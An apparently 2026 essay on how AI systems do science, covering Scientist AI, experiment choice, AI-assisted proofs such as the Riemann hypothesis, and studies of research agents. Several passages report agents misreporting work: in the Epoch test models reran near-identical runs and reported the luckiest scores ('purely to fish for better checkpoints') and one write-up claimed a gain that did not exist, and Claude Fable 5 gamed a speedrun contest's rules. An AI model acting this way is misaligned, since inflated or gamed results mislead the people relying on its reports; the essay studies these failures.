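Nobody has yet shown how much science such a system could do. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, says it is still building toward it. The 2026 paper lists what labeling the training text must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. Bengio and colleagues can cite AlphaFold as evidence that AI can advance science without being an agent, but AlphaFold answers only one type of question.

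### Choosing experiments at random

Scientist AI would choose experiments by predicting what they could reveal. We can check how much this prediction helps by comparing this method with choosing at random, which involves no prediction.

Suppose a drug works at every dose above some threshold, and a laboratory can test any of 1,000 doses. If it always tests the middle of the range still uncertain, it finds the threshold in about ten tests. If it picks at random within that range, it needs about 13. If it picks at random from all the doses, including those whose results it could already predict, it needs about 667. Nearly all of the reduction comes from skipping tests with predictable results. Planning further ahead couldn't improve on the ten tests, because each result provides at most one bit of information and identifying one dose among 1,000 takes almost ten bits.

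However, the laboratory's theory might be wrong. Suppose the drug works only from dose 300 to dose 600. The laboratory tests dose 500 first, finds that it works and never tries anything higher. It concludes that the drug works from dose 300 upward. All ten results agree with this theory, although it is wrong about 400 of the doses. Ten doses chosen at random would reveal the mistake about 97% of the time, by including one dose that works and a higher one that doesn't.

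Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in simulations of a scientific community. Their scientists were simple neural networks that shared data and tried to reconstruct a hidden pattern of several overlapping clusters. Some chose experiments that might refute their theories, some looked for novelty and some chose at random. Random choice led to better theories than the guided strategies. The Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method* quotes Dubova's explanation that the guided scientists developed "an illusion of progress". They collected narrower data, so they were less likely to see evidence against their theories. The study appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, after circulating as a preprint since 2022.

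The result counts against the idea that a discoverer must always choose experiments by their expected outcomes. But the researchers had supplied a limited set of possible experiments, any of which would show the scientists part of the pattern. In a real laboratory, most possible measurements have nothing to do with the question. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) describes a hypothetical researcher who studies charts without using any theory. This researcher picks some chart types at random, along with a task for readers and data that suit those charts. Even so, the researcher has already decided to study charts and knows which data suit which types.

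Dubova also said it was too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. A laboratory could get some of the benefit by choosing a few experiments at random, which would protect against a mistaken theory without requiring a longer plan. In the dose example, two extra tests picked at random from the doses above 500 would have a 96% chance of including one that contradicts the theory.

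### What more computing would remove

Griffiths's alternative to subgoals was to plan all the way to the final goal, so more computing would replace subgoals with more planning. A searcher needs less planning if it has a good measure of progress, such as the information score for tests, or if each trial uses very few resources.

No realistic increase in computing would let a laboratory plan very far ahead. If it can choose among ten experiments at each step, and each has two possible results, planning five steps ahead means considering 3.2 million sequences, and planning ten steps ahead means considering about 10 trillion. A computer that is a thousand times faster can plan just over two steps further in the same time. An AI would usually do better to plan a few steps, estimate how promising the resulting situation is, and plan again after each result. Those estimates can come from an information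 score, past experience or subgoals, so subgoals remain useful even with a lot more computing.

Planning further ahead doesn't by itself give a system goals beyond its task. A chess program that searches 30 moves ahead has no more goals beyond the board than one that searches three. But long laboratory plans have to account for things outside the research problem. A plan for next week may involve only molecules and equipment, while a five-year plan also has to allow for funding, staff and whether the AI will still be running. It therefore becomes harder to separate planning experiments from trying to influence the wider world as plans get longer.

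### Persistence that users pay for

Developers may train AI to pursue outcomes even if discovery doesn't require it. A laboratory that pays for a research agent wants a finished project, so it will prefer an agent that keeps going after a failed experiment. If developers reward agents for finishing long projects, training will favor this persistence.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly argues that developers train assistants to please users, and therefore to "care" about the consequences of what they say, and that this leads to flattery and unintended goals. The Predictor's training would exclude rewards for pleasing users. That could put it at a disadvantage in the market if users prefer an AI that completes their tasks, even if the two were equally good at forming and testing hypotheses.

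If a commercial research agent is persistent, we therefore can't conclude that discovery made it persistent. A better test would give the same research project to an agent trained to finish long tasks and to a Predictor run by simple scheduling code. The Fermat run already partly used the second approach, because its software kept reminding the lead agent to continue.

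## What the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 show about method

Until someone runs that comparison, the best evidence comes from discoveries AI has already made. The biggest came in the last four months of 2026, most of them in mathematics. A finished proof shows which ideas worked, but it rarely shows how many others failed first or who suggested what.

### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

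The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. If true, it limits how much the number of primes up to any point can differ from its expected value.

Simply asking Claude to prove the hypothesis didn't work. Anthropic describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at it. In the attempt, Claude drew on decades of earlier research to raise the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

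The successful attempt involved an expert. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note in which Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a complete proof on November 20. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a situation resembling a simpler one, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so some of the guidance came from another company's AI.

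Other AI results needed much less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Outsiders can't tell how much expertise it required, because Alpöge used an internal model, as Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and his four-page announcement doesn't include his conversations with Claude.

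The announcement does credit one important idea to Claude. The idea builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem, counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

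Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing ten times. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) writes that the decisive idea was to imitate this vanishing with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way to turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million.

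*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the whole argument. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to *y*, and subtract its expected value. The theta lifts and other tools show that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above √*y* in arbitrarily late ranges, each running from some *Y* to *Y*¹·⁵.
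2. A zero with a real part above ½ would make the sums swing higher than that. If the real part were 0.6, the swings at *y* = 10¹² would be roughly *y*⁰·⁶, or 16 million, while √*y* is only one million. So no such zero exists.
3. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none on the other side either.

A number theorist would recognize the parts of the proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote on the day of the release that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and symmetry. Following the argument is harder. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the only reason to take it seriously was the version in Lean. Three days after the release, Maier reported that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof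 from end to end.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026) gives a short derivation of the result from an average over primes but leaves out the arithmetic bound that the derivation needs. People can therefore follow how the estimate leads to the hypothesis, but they still have to rely on the computer for the truth of the estimate.

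The trust placed in the Lean proof is well founded. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the right statement.

### What 17 million lines can tell us

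Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a far shorter proof of the same five theorems. The build times below come from Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

| | First proof | Compact proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of Lean | about 17.4 million | about 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Time to build | 21 hours on a powerful cloud computer | 1 to 2 hours on an ordinary one |

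We can't safely infer from the first proof that Claude ground through the problem without understanding it, or from the second that it understood the problem after all.

Much of the first proof is not specific to primes. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, about 1.1 million lines, and that the rest builds the tools the argument needs, including established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Some of the length was deliberate. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was joking when he mentioned 250,000 pages for a written version. The real figure was about 60,000. He had gone for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he thought most of it was probably unnecessary.

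The joke has already distorted one estimate. Jay uses the 250,000 figure to convert lines to pages and concludes that the compact proof would fill just under 1,300 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 gives about 310 pages. Both estimates are rough because compact code fits more into each line.

How the proof was shortened is more informative than its original length. Volunteers used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8% of the code. Most of the savings came from finding more economical ways to prove the same results. The whole compact proof is about 15 times shorter than the part of the original that Jay counts as the final argument, so the original must have contained a great deal of repetition or roundabout reasoning. We would expect this from a prover that handles many cases separately when one general lemma would cover them.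 But we can't tell whether Claude missed the shorter route or nobody had asked for it.

A better sign of understanding is whether a method carries over to new problems. This one carries over at least a little, because it also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

Readable text can mislead too. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Anyone who read the written proof to learn how the AI reached its verified result would have studied a different argument. An AI proof doesn't have to be opaque, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the October proof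 of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

### Five pages, six papers and a missing credit

On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a transformation maps into itself, the way spinning a globe leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. The paper constructs a transformation that has none.

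*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. People had built similar counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces. The Swedish mathematician Per Enflo published one of about 100 pages in 1987. A model trained on the mathematical literature would very probably have learned from such work that counterexamples were worth looking for.

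A five-page paper can be the result of brute force, because a long search can produce a short answer, as it did with Wolfram's tiny universal Turing machine. A paper that short has no room to describe failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many constructions the model tried.

Two days later, OpenAI released six papers in which another internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if sharp bends are allowed, but not if every bend must be smooth. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean.

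The hard part of this problem has long been checking candidates. Topologists could propose them, but had no good way to show that one wasn't the ordinary sphere. In *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* (2010), Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf and two colleagues reduced the question for some candidates to a number that a computer could calculate from a knot. A nonzero number would have revealed an exotic sphere, but they got zero, which was inconclusive, and other work soon showed that many of the leading candidates were ordinary. Producing more candidates faster wouldn't have helped. An AI that solved the problem had to find both a sphere to test and a way to tell it from the ordinary one, which takes more than the propose-and-check loop that worked for AlphaEvolve.

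We know more about how one other proof relied on human work. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on.

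Mathematicians had been working toward such a proof for decades. In the 1980s, for example, Tadeusz Bałaban replaced space and time with a grid and studied, in a long series of papers, how to keep the theory under control as the grid gets finer. An AI that builds on work like this relies on a search that people partly completed years earlier. If that work goes uncredited, the AI's own share looks larger, and people will underestimate how much guidance an AI needs.

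The same issue had come up in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observed that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers still thought no human should get credit for the solution. These two points are compatible, just as Andrew Wiles needed Ribet's theorem to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and still deserves the credit for the proof.

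### Large searches that people aimed

The division of work is easier to see in the search for high-rank elliptic curves. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve, and one of its rational solutions is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another rational solution, where *x* = 1.29. The rank of a curve, which is 1 in this example, is the number of independent starting solutions you need to reach all the others by steps like this, apart from a finite number of special ones.

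Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Elkies started with families of curves constructed to have high rank, then searched them for curves with even higher rank. A computer can quickly confirm the new record by checking that 32 solutions satisfy the curve's equation and are independent.

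Here most of the guidance came from a human idea and the rest from the search, as we would expect when checking is fast and the search space is enormous. Raising the record by three steps brought nobody closer to knowing whether the ranks have an upper limit. That question needs a proof about all curves, which no list of examples can provide.

The main biological case is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly what ten people work in a year.

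Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

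The dispute affects what the case shows about method, as well as who gets credit. If the agents reached the Copenhagen finding independently, it would be a good example of people and machines converging on the same enzyme because it was there in the data. If somebody pointed the agents toward the right family of genes, the case mostly shows that they can search quickly once told where to look. A log of the instructions people gave before and during the 21 hours would do much to settle which of these happened.

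As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. The agents could compare DNA sequences very quickly, but finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory experiments, which are much slower.

### Wide memory and deep search

In 2021, Yudkowsky conceded that wide memory and deep search might be enough to prove theorems mildly beyond human reach. The Riemann hypothesis was well beyond human reach, so if its proof came from memory and search, those methods can do more than he conceded.

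The evidence for wide memory is good. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could remember that much, and Alpöge admits that he hadn't mastered large parts of it. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* measures how evenly a proof's steps are spread over different fields of mathematics. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, this proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He isn't a mathematician and produced the map automatically, so the details may be wrong, but Tao's first impression of the tools supports the same conclusion.

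Tao said in March that such a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof may well make such a connection, since Stepanov's method and long chains of theta lifts are an unusual pair. An AI that has read both literatures is well placed to find it. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

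Deep search is harder to establish. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess. We know roughly how many positions Deep Blue examined, but nobody has published a comparable count for Claude. By Maier's count, the proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, almost 28 times as many as Claude wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem, but that total leaves out the attempts that failed.

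The search can't have been blind. If Claude had faced two equally plausible options at each of those lemmas, with no way to tell early which was right, the number of possible sequences would have about 246,500 digits. Lean helps by checking each lemma separately, but it shows only that the lemma is true, not that it leads toward the Riemann hypothesis, and most true statements don't. Something had to judge which were worth proving, and Alpöge was partly responsible for judging the overall direction.

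That is the main reason the case doesn't cleanly confirm the concession. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that learns many fairly shallow patterns through self-play, but a person supplied the analogy that determined this proof's approach. Claude's suggestion of √*X* lifts doesn't look especially shallow either. It carried an idea from one setting to another where it had no obvious meaning, and mathematicians usually call that insight. Someone who believes, as Simon did, that insight is only recognition will say that wide memory and insight were never different things.

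The proof also bears on whether such work needs goals in the world. Williams recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. Ngo had guessed that the most promising plans for proving it wouldn't involve seizing resources. The plan that worked took six weeks and a lot of number theory, so Ngo's guess looks right. But Alpöge held the long-term aim and kept returning to it, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would have kept pursuing it alone, or whether it would have needed wider ambitions to do so.

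Yudkowsky didn't find the result reassuring. He wrote that the methods behind it should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI, and compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. We can't tell from these cases which view is right, because every result finished by the end of the year could be checked quickly and reliably. The one biological discovery got only as far as the start of laboratory work.

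### An AI that had no one to copy

Because all these models learned from human mathematics, departures from human practice are more informative than the theta lifts or the 819,000 lemmas. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture of Paul Erdős by a method no human had thought of. At least for that problem, the proof required neither the familiar approach nor expert guidance.

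Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor is a cleaner test because, like AlphaZero, it learned without human examples, but it worked on a problem that mathematicians care about. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices into a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and stands for one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Instead of studying methods that people had invented, AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from random tables that the researchers had built backwards from their solutions.

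It nevertheless rediscovered Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the eight in the school method. This is real convergence, but any searcher who reached seven would have converged too, because Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every method with seven multiplications is essentially Strassen's in another form.

AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices. It also found one that needs only 47 multiplications when all the arithmetic uses just 0 and 1, compared with 49 for Strassen's. A human method is one of many, and we would learn nothing about what the problem requires from a machine that copied it. But AlphaTensor did not have to choose its own problem or invent a concept, because people had designed the game it played.

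Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is more like the 2×2 case or the 4×4 case, but a second proof would help. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If someone can repair the draft, mathematicians can compare two proofs that began independently. A shared central estimate would suggest that any proof needs it, while unrelated arguments would show that the theorem can be proved in more than one way.

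## Whether AI research agents reason as scientists are supposed to

The proof checker Lean can certify a proof however the AI arrived at it. A chemist who asks an AI which metals are dissolved in a beaker gets no such certificate, so it matters more whether the AI tested its ideas and heeded the results. Studies in 2026 found that agents often did neither. It is less clear whether people do much better, or how much this hurts the agents' results.

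### Inside 25,000 runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on problems from eight areas, which fall into three groups:

- Workflow: carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts or operating an atomic force microscope.
- Strategy: planning how to make a molecule from chemicals a laboratory can buy.
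- Hypothesis-driven inquiry: working out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution or the layout of a network of resistors.

In the ion problem, for example, the agent adds reagents, tries flame tests and watches for solids to form. A program calculates what the agent would see from real chemical equilibria. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less of it for other tests.

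The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran separately in two scaffolds, which are programs that pass a model's requests to its tools and return the results. One scaffold had the model write out its reasoning between steps.

The researchers studied a sample of traces, or records of what an agent wrote and did, from that scaffold (619 traces, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and quoted the passage that justified each label. It then linked related steps, such as a result and the belief it contradicted, and the researchers looked for patterns in the links. In a check on 25 traces, two people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, and people agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time. Claude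 was labeling some of its own work, but this agreement suggests it did so fairly.

| What happened in the trace | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

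The agents scored almost perfectly on some workflow problems when the instructions were detailed. On the hardest ion and molecule problems, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%, and the agents had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of about five attempts.

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in how often agents succeeded to the base model's reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate sets of questions. They attribute another 30.1% to the problem's area and scope, and 1.5% to the scaffold. These figures don't explain differences in how often agents ignored evidence.

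The 1.5% also comes from comparing only two scaffolds, both simple loops. Larger changes to the software can have a large effect. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's private reasoning and summarized old steps instead of deleting them.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a more drastic kind of help, starting an agent partway through an earlier successful run. One or two good steps improved its chances on workflow problems, but on the strategy problem and the chemical identification problems it improved only when given almost the whole solution.

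### What would a person score?

Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they give no figures for people. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a co-author, told Science News that human scientists propose a hypothesis, test it and change their minds as needed. Without a human baseline, the study compares agents with this ideal of how scientists are supposed to work.

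Even a careful researcher could do badly on both headline figures. A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored evidence at least once, and a researcher who overlooked one result in 20 would meet that criterion in about 68% of traces with 22 results. The 26% is a share of all coded traces, so agents that had nothing to revise because their first hypothesis was right lower the figure.

Psychologists have found that people, too, often fail to reason as scientists are supposed to. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Only six students announced it without first announcing a wrong one, and many tested only sets that fitted their first idea. In 2004 Jonathan Fugelsang and colleagues reported that working scientists in laboratory meetings were often reluctant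 at first to accept that an unexpected result was real, but often changed their theories after seeing it again.

That reluctance is sometimes sensible, because a surprising result may come from a dirty test tube. It also means that our judgment of a scientist depends on how long we watch. Someone who analyzed only the first meeting after a surprising result might conclude that the scientists had ignored it, and an agent's trace may cover only that first reaction.

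A human baseline would be fairly easy to get for the ion problem, since it uses a procedure taught in introductory chemistry. Researchers could ask chemists to think aloud while solving it, then code what they say in the same way. Neither record would be complete, though. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models' written reasoning can leave out influences on their answers, so an agent may have used a result without mentioning it. People also leave things out, as the 19 medicinal chemists did when they tried to explain their choices.

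### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent can also reach a correct result and explain it incorrectly. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper accepted at an ICML workshop, examines 28 attempts to tell muons from electrons in a simulation. Both particles give off light as they pass through ice, and a detector records when each photon arrives. A good way to tell the particles apart is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. In one set of runs at 10 meters, that share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

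Claude Opus 4.6 did not find this measure in any of five attempts without hints, but it used the measure correctly in all five attempts when Eulig gave it the formula.

In three of the attempts without hints, the agent measured something that looked similar, the share of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 meters, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, which separated the particles well. The agent concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, which is the reverse of the truth. The difference arose because electrons had produced about eight times as many photons. With more photons, a few are more likely to arrive very late, which lengthens the event so that nearly all the others fall in its first quarter. At 25 meters, where both particles produced only about four photons, the two shares were equal.

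In five more attempts, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions. The agent rejected it every time because its data showed otherwise. But in one attempt, it then recommended a different measure and defended it with claims that its own tables contradicted.

Altogether, Eulig counted results that looked right but had wrong explanations in 4 of 20 attempts by Claude and 3 of 8 by two older Gemini models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini. One person did all the coding, using a single simulation, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

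A wrong explanation is harmless for many purposes. If a laboratory will only use its detector at 10 meters, the flawed measure works. The explanation matters when someone relies on it in new conditions, as scientists routinely do. Eulig therefore proposes working out what the agent's explanation predicts at a different distance and checking that prediction. This check caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three took a second check, which requires already knowing the right measure. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the cases, so they may do worse on new ones.

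### Laws that nobody had written down

Some critics say language models can only recombine rules they have read. Rowstron and Chadha, at the British research funding agency ARIA, tested this claim with five invented worlds in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Each world had about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth, and three to six fictitious instruments. An agent called Albert could experiment for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory.

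GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world about cause and effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two of the chemistry rules but all the causal ones. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen considerably over six months of model releases.

Rowstron and Chadha scored the models generously. They used each model's best run out of three, so a model that finds every rule 30% of the time would appear to succeed 66% of the time. They also didn't subtract points for false rules, so a model that found three rules and invented two others would score the same as one that found three and invented none.

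Still, nobody could have found these rules by remembering them, so Albert had to experiment and draw conclusions from what it saw. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can't learn from evidence. However, the software around the model supplied some of the scientific method by making one agent propose several hypotheses and another choose which to test. Albert's success therefore doesn't show that a discoverer can do without those habits.

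### Two tests of open-ended research

Two later studies gave agents questions that human researchers had recently worked on.

The first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train language models. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

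Both models reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier scores. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, so a useless method can appear to improve results.

The comparison is harsh in one respect. Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, and we don't know how many human teams with the same computing time would have matched it. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

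In the second test, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 one research question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

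The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. What they did next was the problem:

- They dropped good hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left.
- They didn't start again. When AI reviewers criticized the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
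- They misjudged their resources. Both finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent overspent early instead.

These agents revised their beliefs after negative results, which would count in their favor by the trace study's criteria, but they revised them too much. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and a small experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A negative result lowers the chance that the hypothesis is true only from 50% to 42%. Giving up at that point obeys the rule to revise beliefs after a negative result, but it abandons a hypothesis that is still worth testing.

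There were only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Peer review is inconsistent for human work, too. Two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But the authors probably weren't just biased, because the agents' own AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance.

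### Are the human norms dispensable?

The AI proofs of 2026 succeeded whether or not the models handled evidence as scientists are supposed to. There is a similar hint in the trace study, where agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces on workflow problems, where they did best, and in 60% of those on hypothesis-driven problems, where they did worse. In a known procedure, many results only confirm that a step worked, so ignoring them does little harm.

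Tasks with a clear score also support the view that an AI doesn't need to follow the norms of scientific reasoning. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 produced the best result, but it also gamed the rules. Because speed and accuracy can be measured directly, an agent can try an idea for a bad reason and keep it if it works.

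The ion problems, Eulig's detector and Kirgis and colleagues' two questions support the other view, because in those cases the agent had to notice its own mistakes. Epoch's test also had a score, but training runs were expensive and their results noisy. The scientific norm against reporting only the luckiest run exists for this situation, and the models broke it, which made their write-ups misleading.

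Agents seem able to do without the norms of scientific reasoning where something outside them catches errors easily and reliably. Elsewhere, their failures are consistent with harm from ignoring those norms, but could have other causes, such as poor research taste. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into an approach.

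Imposing the norms on an agent would help show whether they lead to more discoveries. Eulig tried this on a small scale, with five attempts that had to follow set steps, including a challenge to their own conclusions. Claude gave no wrong explanations with the steps, but gave them in three of five attempts without the steps. However, only one of the five attempts with the steps chose a version of the good measure, and both Gemini models still gave wrong explanations. In this case, following the method prevented some false claims but produced few discoveries.

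### Do newer models change the picture?

The trace study's percentages come from models that were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer models are much better at many research tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training program. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a larger METR investigation, which concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is doing research.

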